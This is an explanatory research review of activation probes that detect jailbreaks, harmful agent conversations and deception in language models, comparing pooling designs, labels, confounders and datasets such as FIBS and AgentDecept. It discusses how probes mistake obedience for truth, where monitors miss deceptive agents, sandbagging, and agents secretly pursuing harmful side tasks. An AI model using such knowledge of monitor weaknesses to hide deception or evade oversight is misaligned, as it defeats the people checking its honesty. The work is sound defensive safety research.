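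The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a form of maximum pooling on its own. The final probe was trained only on short prompts, but its design depended partly on long ones, because AlphaEvolve used them in scoring candidates.

### What training on long inputs costs and buys

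Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. This is the most direct evidence on whether short training data helps or hurts transfer to long inputs. The comparison isn't perfectly matched because the second probe also trained on more data, but a few more short prompts would be unlikely to have the same effect.

Training on long prompts, however, cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. Pooling over rolling windows avoided this expense and brought the weighted error to within 0.3 percentage points of the probe trained on long prompts. A developer who can't afford long training data can therefore remove most of the extra error by changing the pooling, but not by altering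 the short prompts.

Better pooling helped much less with other kinds of new data. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that Gemini had rewritten as stories. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% and 36%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Their evidence is stronger for the architecture, because their list of 3,175 training examples includes only 41 multi-turn attacks and the main results don't compare probes trained with and without them.

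A rolling window is also not always the best choice. When Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on public datasets, with training and test examples from the same source, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.969 for maximum pooling. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that attention did best overall on its test datasets, slightly ahead of a plain mean, and that the mean did best with little training data. Maximum and rolling-window probes came close on only one of the datasets, and a last-token probe consistently did badly. The case for windows applies only to short signals in long inputs, much as attention and maximum pooling helped when typos had damaged some tokens more than others.

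### Where to cut a long transcript

Even a developer who trains on long transcripts has to cut them somewhere. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe trained on 52,387 conversations with AI agents, with a median length of 18,600 tokens. They cut the longest conversations at about 221,000 tokens, and only at the end of a complete chunk, meaning a single request, action or explanation. A language model had labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless based on the conversation up to that point, so removing later chunks can't make the earlier labels wrong.

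Labels that apply to a whole transcript lack this protection. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 transcripts as harmful because each contains one short harmful passage, equally likely to be anywhere, and then keeps only half of each transcript. About 500 of them lose the passage but keep the label. If these are multi-turn attacks, the remaining text is the innocent-looking lead-up, and the probe learns to flag conversations that only resemble the start of an attack.

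Alfano and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by training otherwise identical probes on each. The probes were recurrent, meaning they update a small memory at every token instead of averaging. The scores below are AUROCs limited to false-alarm rates under 10% and rescaled so that chance is still 0.5.

| Labels used in training | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help from the model | Classifying whole transcripts |
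|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per transcript | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

When trained with one label per transcript, the probe detected whether a transcript contained harm but was poor at locating it. Such a probe might do well on whole transcripts and badly on shortened ones, though the researchers did not test this. Attention pooling was also worse at locating harm than the main recurrent probe, even with chunk labels and long training data. It scored 0.786 over all chunks, compared with 0.884 for the recurrent probe, but their scores on whole transcripts were closer, at 0.930 and 0.950.

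Training on long data did not remove the effect of length either. Every method became worse at detection as the text before a chunk grew. Only 29 transcripts had chunks preceded by 128,000 or more tokens, and long transcripts differed in content from short ones, so Alfano and colleagues don't attribute the decline to length alone.

### Training on every prefix, or on random ones

A monitor that runs while the model is still generating a response has to evaluate incomplete text, so it seems natural to train it on incomplete text. *Representation Engineering* uses an early version of this method, cutting each response after every token in turn and collecting the activation at the end of each shortened version.

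Deleting later text doesn't change a token's activation, so a probe that trains on each token of a full response separately has already trained on every prefix. Cutting responses at random would only change how often the probe trains on each position. If the cut is equally likely to fall after any of n tokens, token j is kept with probability (n − j + 1)/n. In a 100-token response, the first token is always kept, the 50th is kept 51% of the time, and the last only 1%. Random cuts would therefore give the least weight to the end of the response, where the model has processed the most evidence.

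Training on every prefix also requires choosing a label for early prefixes. If a response becomes harmful only in its last paragraph, labelling every token as harmful teaches the probe to flag the harmless opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a loss that reduces this problem by giving most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. A harmless opening with low scores then contributes little to the loss, whatever its label. The paper's probes also average their scores over a sliding window during training, so a single odd token has less influence.

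For a probe that averages over a whole response, random cuts would create new training examples. The most plausible benefit is removing length as a confounder. If deceptive replies in the training data average 200 tokens and honest ones 50, a probe may learn to use features associated with long replies. Cutting replies in both classes to the same range of lengths would make those features less useful, as long as the remaining text still supports the label. But cutting can't produce an example longer than the original, so it can't prepare a probe for long inputs.

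No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of random truncation, prefix training or token dropping on a probe's transfer to new datasets. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) measures how well a probe can use different-sized portions of a model's written reasoning to predict whether the model will go on to give an unsafe answer. The results show how early in the reasoning the probe can make this prediction, but they can't show whether training on partial text helps, because there is no matching probe trained on complete reasoning.

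## Removing confounders and widening the data instead

Degradation deals with confounders indirectly, by damaging the training text in the hope of weakening the confounder more than the signal. A developer could instead add examples in which the confounder points to the wrong label, as Kaushik and colleagues did with rewritten film reviews. They could also collect undamaged examples from more sources, so that a confounder in one source is unlikely to appear in all of them.

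The earlier formula for a linear classifier's weight on a yes-or-no feature, log(q/(1 − q)), gives a rough comparison. Suppose a confounder agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples.

| Change to the training data | Agreement with the label | Weight on the confounder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| Degradation that leaves the confounder readable | 90% | 2.20 |
| Degradation that randomizes the confounder in half the examples | 70% | 0.85 |
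| An equal number of new examples, in which the confounder is unrelated to the label | 70% | 0.85 |
| An equal number of new examples, in which the confounder agrees with the label 10% of the time | 50% | 0 |

Reversed examples help the most per example, but using them requires knowing what the confounder is. Adding data from new sources doesn't require that knowledge, but it helps only if the confounder predicts the label less reliably in those sources. No published experiment appears to have compared degradation with both alternatives on the same probe and test data, so any comparison has to draw on separate studies.

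### Characters with false beliefs

The best evidence on reversed examples comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who first built a difficult test for lie detectors. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict reality. Five come from real life (such as a flat-earther), five from fiction (such as a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation), and five from history (such as a medieval physician). A prompt could describe the character, as in "You are a dogmatic astrologer", but not say how to answer the questions.

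Each character has roughly 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs contradict the facts. Claude Opus 4.8 developed the questions from human-written examples, and the first author checked the final set. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B then answered every question twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 replies. The researchers kept only questions that the models got right as ordinary assistants, so every false reply in character is to a question the model can answer correctly.

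In this form the dataset has a confounder, because every false reply follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's. The researchers removed it by inserting both replies after the character's prompt, a version they call shared-persona prefill. A probe then has to rank "the Moon landing was real" above "the government filmed it in a studio" when both appear as the words of a conspiracy theorist.

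### Three tests that set truth against something else

To find out what the probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues built three more test sets, each of which reverses the usual link between truth and another property:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually give true statements a higher probability than false ones. Here, the model plays a game that awards a point for each false answer. After 16 rounds, it gives the false answer a higher probability in every test pair.
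- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The false answer matches Nora's belief, but nobody has told the model to give it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum and requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the incorrect one, "[11]", follows it.

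They tested eight earlier probes and a version of one that they had adapted to chat. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduced one of the largest datasets, DolusChat, which has about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. Both replies in a pair follow the same prompt, so a probe can't predict the label from the prompt alone.

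The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high score means that the probe ranks true answers above false ones.

| Training data | Characters, own prompts | Characters, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
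| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Short roleplays (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (*Representation Engineering*) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Did-You-Lie (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
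| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe, with forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Almost every earlier probe fails the compliance test. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032, meaning it ranked the obedient false answer above the disobedient true one in about 97% of pairs. The only earlier probe with a high score, 0.956, ranks answers backwards on two of the other four tests, so its score here isn't evidence that it detects truth.

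The same training data can also produce different confounders in different models. The DolusChat probe's score on compliance was 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. A developer therefore can't rely on confounder tests run on another model.

### Forced-opposite questions

The new probe starts from the recipe in the table's second row, which trains on simple true and false statements in a chat. It adds questions that force truth and obedience apart. To make them, a developer would:

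1. Turn a fact into a yes-or-no question, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O.
2. Add a system prompt that demands the wrong answer, in this case "No matter the question, always answer with No."
3. Make two training examples, one with "Yes" as the model's reply and one with "No".
4. Label the replies by their correctness. "Yes" counts as honest although it disobeys the prompt, and "No" counts as deceptive although it obeys.
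5. Do the same for questions whose correct answer is "No", such as whether oxygen has the symbol Ne, so that the word itself doesn't predict the label.
6. Train on these questions together with ordinary statements and negated ones, with equal weight on each of the three formats.

A small calculation shows why this works. Let t be +1 for a correct reply and −1 for an incorrect one, and let o be +1 for an obedient reply and −1 for a disobedient one. The probe's score is

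w_t t + w_o o

In the ordinary examples, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a false statement is also disobedient and o always equals t. A correct reply scores w_t + w_o, and the data don't determine how to split this score between the two weights. A penalty on large weights would split it equally, for example with a weight of 1 on each. In the forced-opposite examples, o equals −t, so a correct reply scores w_t − w_o. With equal weights, correct and incorrect replies both score 0. The smallest weights that give correct replies a score of 2 in both kinds of example are w_t = 2 and w_o = 0.

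The questions also make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. Von Klinski and colleagues checked that the wrong answer, which follows the instructions, received more than 99% of the probability the models gave to the two answers.

Only a third of the training data is forced-opposite, so obedience still agrees with the label in about two thirds of the examples. This is harmless when truth alone can classify nearly every example. If the truth signal were noisier, the probe would put a weight of log 2, or 0.69, on obedience, according to the formula at the start of this section, and a developer would do better with equal numbers of obedient and disobedient true answers.

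### How much the reversed examples contributed

With a shared prompt on Llama 3.3 70B, the new probe scored 0.976 and the closest earlier recipe scored 0.885. An ablation that adds the changes one at a time separates the effect of the new questions from that of the readout position.

| Training data | Readout | Characters, shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
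| Statements | End-of-turn marker | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in a chat | End-of-turn marker | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same two topics, with forced-opposite questions | End-of-turn marker | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Three topics, with forced-opposite questions | End-of-turn marker | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Moving the readout by one token produced most of the improvement on the characters but hardly affected compliance. The forced-opposite questions fixed compliance completely and removed about four fifths of the remaining ranking errors on the characters. Adding more ordinary statements probably wouldn't have the same effect, because truth and obedience would still go together in them. Adding facts on a third topic made almost no difference.

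The perfect scores on the confounder tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the training data reverses two of the same properties as the tests. The shared-prompt test has a similar overlap, since its true reply is both unlikely and out of character. The rise from 0.899 to 0.980 when each reply follows its own prompt is more independent evidence, because both replies fit their prompts and a probe can't use obedience to identify the true one.

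On the Gemma models, the forced-opposite questions made an even bigger difference. With a shared prompt, the closest earlier recipe scored 0.668 on Gemma 3 and 0.215 on Gemma 4, while the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988. The DolusChat probe scored slightly higher than the new one on Gemma 3, at 0.934. Its training data also controls for the prompt, by a different method, so the two most reliable recipes both remove an unwanted link between context and label.

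Degrading the training text probably wouldn't have achieved this. A misspelled instruction to answer "No" is still an instruction, and the writing styles that helped Kumar's probes wouldn't change whether a reply follows an instruction.

The method's main limit is that it removes only the confounders someone has thought of. Did-You-Lie, the probe mentioned earlier, passed all three confounder tests on Gemma 4 but failed under a shared prompt. The new probe may have similar weaknesses. It did worst on fictional characters for every model, and on Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may have learned facts about well-described fictional worlds in a way that is hard to separate from facts about the real world. Their tests also cover only single-turn conversations, and none involves an agent hiding what it has done.

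### Whether one detector can cover every kind of deception

The third topic's small effect agrees with the larger, 2,000-probe experiment described earlier, in which Natarajan and colleagues found that the subject of the training facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of instructions explained 70.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 4.5% and 71.0%. A developer who widens the training data should therefore vary the kind of deception before varying the subject matter.

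The researchers used an older taxonomy of human deception and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write instructions for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment, white lies and lying under pressure. They then tested whether a probe trained on a specific type does better than one trained on the generic instruction to be a deceptive person. The table shows some of their results on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test dataset | Generic instruction | Best type-specific instruction |
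|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model must convince someone of a lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best instruction often suited the dataset. Concealment worked best for sandbagging, and lying under pressure worked best for the last dataset in the list. The single probe that did best on validation data averaged only 0.721, so Natarajan and colleagues argue that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train a probe for each, instead of looking for a universal detector.

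In one of their examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was asked whether the company knew of software problems before two crashes, and it answered truthfully. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to lie outright did not. The researchers suggest that the generic probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would be another case of a probe confusing truth with obedience.

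The average of 0.797 overstates what a developer would get, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after testing them all on it. In a fairer check, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset, and it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 by chance, and beat the generic probe for 12.

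This is good evidence that probes each trained on one kind of deception differ from one another, but weaker evidence against a universal detector, because every candidate was trained on a single pair of instructions. Training one probe on all the pairs together might have produced a direction that works more widely, or a poor compromise.

### A wide dataset of falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, trained one probe on many kinds of falsehood. For *Telling FIBS*, they assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own source or format, and limited each family to 8,000. A transcript counts as positive if the model's last reply contains something the model should know is false, usually because earlier text contradicts it.

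| Source | Families | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets with a follow-up question added | 19 | 76% |
| Replies that various models wrote in deception games, under pressure to lie, or after acting disreputably | 5 | 18% |
| Special cases, such as very long transcripts and false reports of what a software tool returned | 4 | 6% |

The dataset is broad, and its follow-up questions also remove confounders. After an honest or deceptive reply, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the transcript ends with one of two answers.

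| First reply | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Yes | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the honesty of the first reply nor the word "Yes" predicts the label, and no weighted sum of the two does either. A linear probe can succeed only if the model's activations already combine the two into something like "this answer is false".

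Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. They added replies from other sources to the families where models wrote their own lies, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. Claude Fable 5's check of the labels suggests that only about 0.74% are wrong.

To measure the effect of more data, researchers trained probes on sets of 3,000 to 152,980 transcripts, using activations from three large models. They tested the probes on 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios in which an AI agent secretly works on a harmful side task while doing an ordinary job. AUROC was still rising at the largest training set, where the best probe reached 0.987.

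Every training set behind that curve contained all 28 families, so the curve shows the effect of adding transcripts rather than families. The smaller sets drew equally from each family, with about 107 transcripts per family at the smallest size, and the full set averaged 5,464 per family. A larger sample does include more varied prompts within each family, but the curve doesn't show how well a probe would do if trained on one family, or ten. To find out, a researcher could fix the total at 5,000 transcripts and vary the number of families they come from. Checkervarty's mixed results from combining text by several models suggest that more sources won't always help.

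Only 5.5% of the dataset's transcripts include the model's reasoning, and most of the situations are simple and artificial. FAR.AI addressed the second problem in November 2026 with *SynthDeception*, a fully synthetic dataset of realistic scenarios in which AI agents work in several fields. It serves as training data for new probes and as a test of the probes trained on FIBS. Its realism could make it a better match for the agents that developers want to monitor. But machine-written scenarios may also share a style, and a shared style in synthetic emails seems to have misled Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam probes.

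Other evidence also suggests that coverage matters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used lie detectors to decide which of a model's replies needed careful human review during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. But the method was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the replies it had to screen.

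### Training on a model's own lies

Most of the successful training data in this section is off-policy. Researchers have often suspected that off-policy data contributes to poor transfer, since a model may process someone else's lie differently from its own.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, an Anthropic fellowship project. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one, a chess program faces permanent shutdown if it plays too well. In others, the user holds a mistaken opinion or the model plays a company's spokesperson. For factual lies, the researchers first asked a neutral question to find out what the model believed, then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction.

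These detectors were the fine-tuned language models mentioned earlier, not activation probes. Training versions of Gemma 3 on sets of about 5,000 examples raised AUROC on familiar types of lie from 0.60 to 0.95. On unseen types, the AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 was barely better than that from asking a model without this training.

Combining several datasets did not help detectors generalize to new types of lie, and most of the improvement it did bring came from the first 400 examples. Transfer depended on superficial similarity. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't do an ASCII task worked fairly well on deliberately bad chess, where the model also pretends to lack an ability, but one trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay.

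On-policy data is therefore not enough for good transfer, and other results suggest it isn't necessary either. The FIBS transcripts are off-policy for almost every model Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, yet the probes worked on agents that wrote their own text. The forced-opposite probe also trained only on replies the researchers supplied, and it scored at least 0.945 on each model's own replies, both in and out of character.

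von Klinski and colleagues also checked whether off-policy text was confusing their probes at test time. They inserted the characters' false replies after the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the model would be unlikely to write them. The average AUROC of the ten probes was 0.798, compared with 0.778 on the original on-policy replies and 0.676 when both replies followed the character's prompt. Replies in an unfamiliar context did not lower the average unless the context also set truth against obedience and likelihood.

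Keeping authorship uncorrelated with the label matters more. If the monitored model wrote all the honest replies and another model wrote all the lies, a probe could learn to recognise the author. Off-policy data also has a practical advantage when the text alone determines the label, because a developer can label it once and use it with any model. But labelling a lie that depends on what a particular model believes requires questioning that model. No published experiment appears to have compared otherwise identical probes trained with on-policy and off-policy versions of the same lies, which would show how much the choice matters.

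### Why one wide dataset transferred and the other didn't

Varied data worked for Hollinsworth and colleagues but not for Hopkins and colleagues, and their experiments differ in so many ways that several explanations are possible.

The most plausible explanation is that the two datasets treat confounders differently. In the examples that Hopkins and colleagues give, the prompt often reveals the label. Only the chess program that lies has been threatened with shutdown. In another setting, a star marks an incorrect answer only in the example where the model lies about its reasoning. A detector could score highly by recognising threats and stars, and combining the datasets would only teach it more such cues. The researchers suspect that some of their detectors learned to detect a change of context. The four-way design of the FIBS follow-up questions makes such shortcuts much harder.

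The FIBS probes also had an easier test in one respect. Before scoring an agent's action, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores after "Yes" and "No". Most of the training transcripts end the same way, so the probe had been trained on that format, although the agent's situation was new to it. Hopkins and colleagues asked about lying in the same words throughout, so a familiar question can't be the whole explanation.

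Label errors may have contributed too. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the labels that Hopkins and colleagues had originally assigned, and 46% in a setting where models judged their own earlier claims. The main experiments used the revised labels, but the researchers say that they find even these hard to trust. If a fraction e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a perfect detector's AUROC is

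(1 − e)² + e(1 − e) = 1 − e

The score of 0.95 on familiar lies means random errors can't have affected much more than 5% of those labels, but it doesn't rule out systematic errors. If a judge always counts a certain kind of roleplay as lying, a detector can learn that rule from the training data, score well on similar examples, and fail elsewhere.

Some of the labelled lies may not be lies. When a model picks a wrong answer because a star marks it, and then explains the choice without mentioning the star, the model may have no internal record of why it chose that answer. In that case, no detector could learn to detect a lie. FIBS mostly avoids this problem by using falsehoods that the transcript contradicts.

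Model size could also matter. The FIBS curve comes from very large models, such as Qwen3.5-397B, and probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models with at most 27 billion parameters. They also tried Qwen3-235B, but it scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning, which left almost no room to measure an improvement.

Finally, fine-tuning can create new features that fit the training set's quirks, but training a probe can't. This might protect a probe from some overfitting, although the failures of earlier linear probes show that the protection is limited.

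Both teams have released their data, so other researchers could test these explanations. They could train a probe on the lies that Hopkins and colleagues collected, leaving out the same types, to see whether fine-tuning was the cause. They could also fine-tune Gemma 3 on FIBS and test it on those left-out types to see whether the training data was the cause.

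## Testing whether the degradation helped

David and colleagues tested typo augmentation only on familiar datasets, so it is still unknown whether the typos improve transfer. An experiment to test this has to separate the effect of the typos from the effects of a larger training set, a better-tuned penalty, and luck in choosing the settings or the test data.

### Fix the target shift first

A researcher should decide which kind of new data the probe has to handle before training anything. Otherwise, they could easily try many kinds and report only the one on which the degradation helped. Kramár and colleagues listed nine error rates they wanted to reduce and specified which kinds of data belonged in training, validation and testing. Four kinds appeared only in the test set: long attacks, long harmless prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as stories.

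*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for monitors of AI agents. The researcher fixes the probe, the rule for setting the threshold and the unit for counting false alarms, then uses the test set once. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, which was too few, so the procedure set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which a careless report could have presented as a false-alarm rate of zero.

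The researcher should also split the data before degrading it. If a prompt is in the training set and its misspelled copy is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the prompt. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also occurred in its training set. Removing them barely changed the probe's AUROC (from 0.934 to 0.942), but a researcher can't know that without checking. Whole datasets can also overlap. David and colleagues list the same source for two of their 29 datasets, both of Python instructions, so holding one out for testing may still leave near-copies of it in the training data.

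### Tune the plain probe and train matched controls

Research on text classifiers shows that poor tuning can lower a baseline's score. In *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) retrained BERT without augmentation, but for longer and with better settings than earlier studies had used. On one task its score rose from 48.6 to 66.8. Across the tasks they compared, they found that careful tuning usually improved scores more than augmentation had in earlier studies.

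They then compared several ways of enlarging very small training sets tenfold. The table gives average scores over five tasks.

| Training data | 10 original examples | 20 original examples |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Exact copies added | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Copies with words swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Copies translated into German and back | 48.8 | 57.4 |
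| New examples written by GPT-3.5 after reading three originals | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| More real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Altered copies did no better than exact ones, so the alterations themselves contributed almost nothing. New examples helped much more.

Exact copies can change even a linear probe. The widely used scikit-learn library, with which Fomin trained his probes, fits logistic regression by minimizing

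½(w·w) + C × (sum of the losses)

Adding five copies of every example multiplies the sum by six, which has the same effect as multiplying C by six. A researcher who adds five misspelled copies and leaves C alone has therefore also cut the relative strength of the L2 penalty to a sixth. To avoid this problem, the researcher should tune C separately for each of four probes:

1. A plain probe, trained on the original examples.
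2. A matched control, trained on the originals and exact copies.
3. A degraded probe, trained on the originals and the same number of misspelled copies.
4. A probe trained on the originals and the same number of new, undamaged examples.

Comparing the degraded probe with the matched control isolates the effect of the typos. The fourth probe shows whether collecting more data would have been a better use of the effort. If you replace the original examples with degraded ones, as David and colleagues did, the plain probe is already a matched control.

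The robot experiment in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* is a good template for the rest of the design. The researchers trained a released model for 2,000 more steps on the same demonstrations, with either the original or paraphrased instructions. They tested every version from the same 250 starting positions. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Further training | Original instruction | Paraphrase of a kind used in training | Withheld phrasing |
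|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Original instructions (matched control) | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Paraphrases in half of the examples | 82.4% | 78.4% | Not reported |
| Paraphrases in every example | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

In the control, extra training alone barely helped with paraphrases. The control also had a similar small loss on the original instructions, so the paraphrases did not cause most of that loss. A second training run gave nearly the same result. Repeated tests of the unchanged model differed by up to 2 points, so differences of that size mean little.

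A model can also become robust to rewording by ignoring the instruction. To check for this, the researchers gave the robot the instruction for a different task, and its success rate fell to 2.8%. A probe needs a similar check, because a probe that gives every message the same score is also unaffected by typos. For example, a researcher could change a request to write a phishing email into a request to recognise one and check that the score falls.

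The test labels need checking as well. One of the robot researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases in the evaluation changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. The conclusions held without those 78, but similar errors could change the conclusions of another experiment.

### Vary the strength without using the test set

The researcher should try several strengths of degradation, for example one, three and ten typos per message, and compare each with no typos. A useful degradation will probably help over a range of strengths and then start to hurt as it destroys the signal. If only one strength in the middle helps, the gain is more likely to be luck.

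Choosing the best degradation strength on the test set exaggerates the benefit. If ten settings are equally good and each measured detection rate has a random error of about 2 points, the highest will be about 3 points too high on average. Kramár and colleagues saw a similar effect among their 100 copies of each probe, where the copy that did best on the test set was often much better than the one they had chosen on validation data. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the strength on one left-out dataset and testing on another. Each control should get the same number of tuning attempts.

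The researcher should repeat the experiment with new typos and new data splits each time to measure how much the result depends on chance. Changing only the random seed of a logistic regression doesn't measure this, because fitting it to the same data always gives the same probe.

The degradation should also affect both classes equally. This is easy to get wrong because some edits apply only to certain messages. For example, replacing a final question mark affects only messages that end in one, and harmless messages may contain more questions. If 60% of malicious messages and 40% of harmless ones contain damage, the damage agrees with the label 60% of the time. By the earlier formula, log(q/(1 − q)), a linear probe would give it a weight of 0.41. To check for this imbalance, the researcher can train a classifier on only the number and type of edits in each message. Its AUROC should be close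 to 0.5.

### Test on familiar and new data

Every probe then needs testing on clean messages from familiar datasets and at each of the three steps of generalization: on the degradation used in training, on an unseen degradation, and on new datasets. The new datasets should include clean messages, because a gain on those is the strongest evidence that the probe learned something more general from the degradation than how to handle typos.

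Results for each dataset matter as much as the average, because a change to the training data can help with one kind of attack and hurt with others. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On three of the four models tested, it rarely caught jailbreaks that add a specially constructed suffix to a harmful request. They replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with examples of these jailbreaks and, in a separate control, with other ordinary harmful prompts. The table shows detection rates at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

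| Model and reference prompts | Suffix jailbreak | Average of 11 other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3, ordinary replacements | 0.2% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3, jailbreak examples | 100% | 72.7% |
| Mistral, original | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Mistral, ordinary replacements | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Mistral, jailbreak examples | 32.4% | 9.5% |

On Llama 3, the new examples fixed the problem with a modest downside. On Mistral, they didn't help detect the suffix jailbreak, and they ruined detection of the other jailbreaks.

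### How many new datasets are enough

Results vary so much between new datasets that a small average gain can easily be due to chance. David and colleagues found that typing errors changed the last-token probe's detection rate on their seven mixed datasets by −11.2, −8.1, −3.9, −3.4, −1.3, −0.4 and +3.8 points. The average change is −3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0. If the seven are treated as a random sample of datasets, the 95% interval for the average runs from −8.1 to +1.1. Seven datasets are too few to establish even that typos lower detection on new data, let alone that typo augmentation raises it. Adding more prompts from the same datasets would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the variation is between datasets.

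Suppose that the gain from a degradation has a standard deviation of s points between datasets and an average of g. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

8(s/g)²

datasets, plus a few more when the answer is small. If s is 5, as it was for the effect of typos, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about ten datasets and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 50.

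These numbers apply only if the researcher tests both probes on the same datasets and compares them on each one. The detection rate itself had a standard deviation of 37 points across the seven datasets. If each probe had its own test datasets, detecting a 5-point difference would take almost 900 datasets per probe.

### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC can leave out a lot about a probe's performance, as the probes in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) show. The benchmark gives AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and puts them under pressure, for example by making a tool fail. A language model then compares each agent's report with the record of what the agent did. The researchers replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, trained probes on its activations, and tested the probes on transcripts from Gemini agents.

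| Probe | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit false claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of three kinds of deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The probe for false claims caught only seven of the 37 deceptive transcripts (18.9%) at a 1% false alarm rate, even though its AUROC was nearly perfect at 0.979. With so few transcripts, the 95% interval for that detection rate runs from about 9% to 34%.

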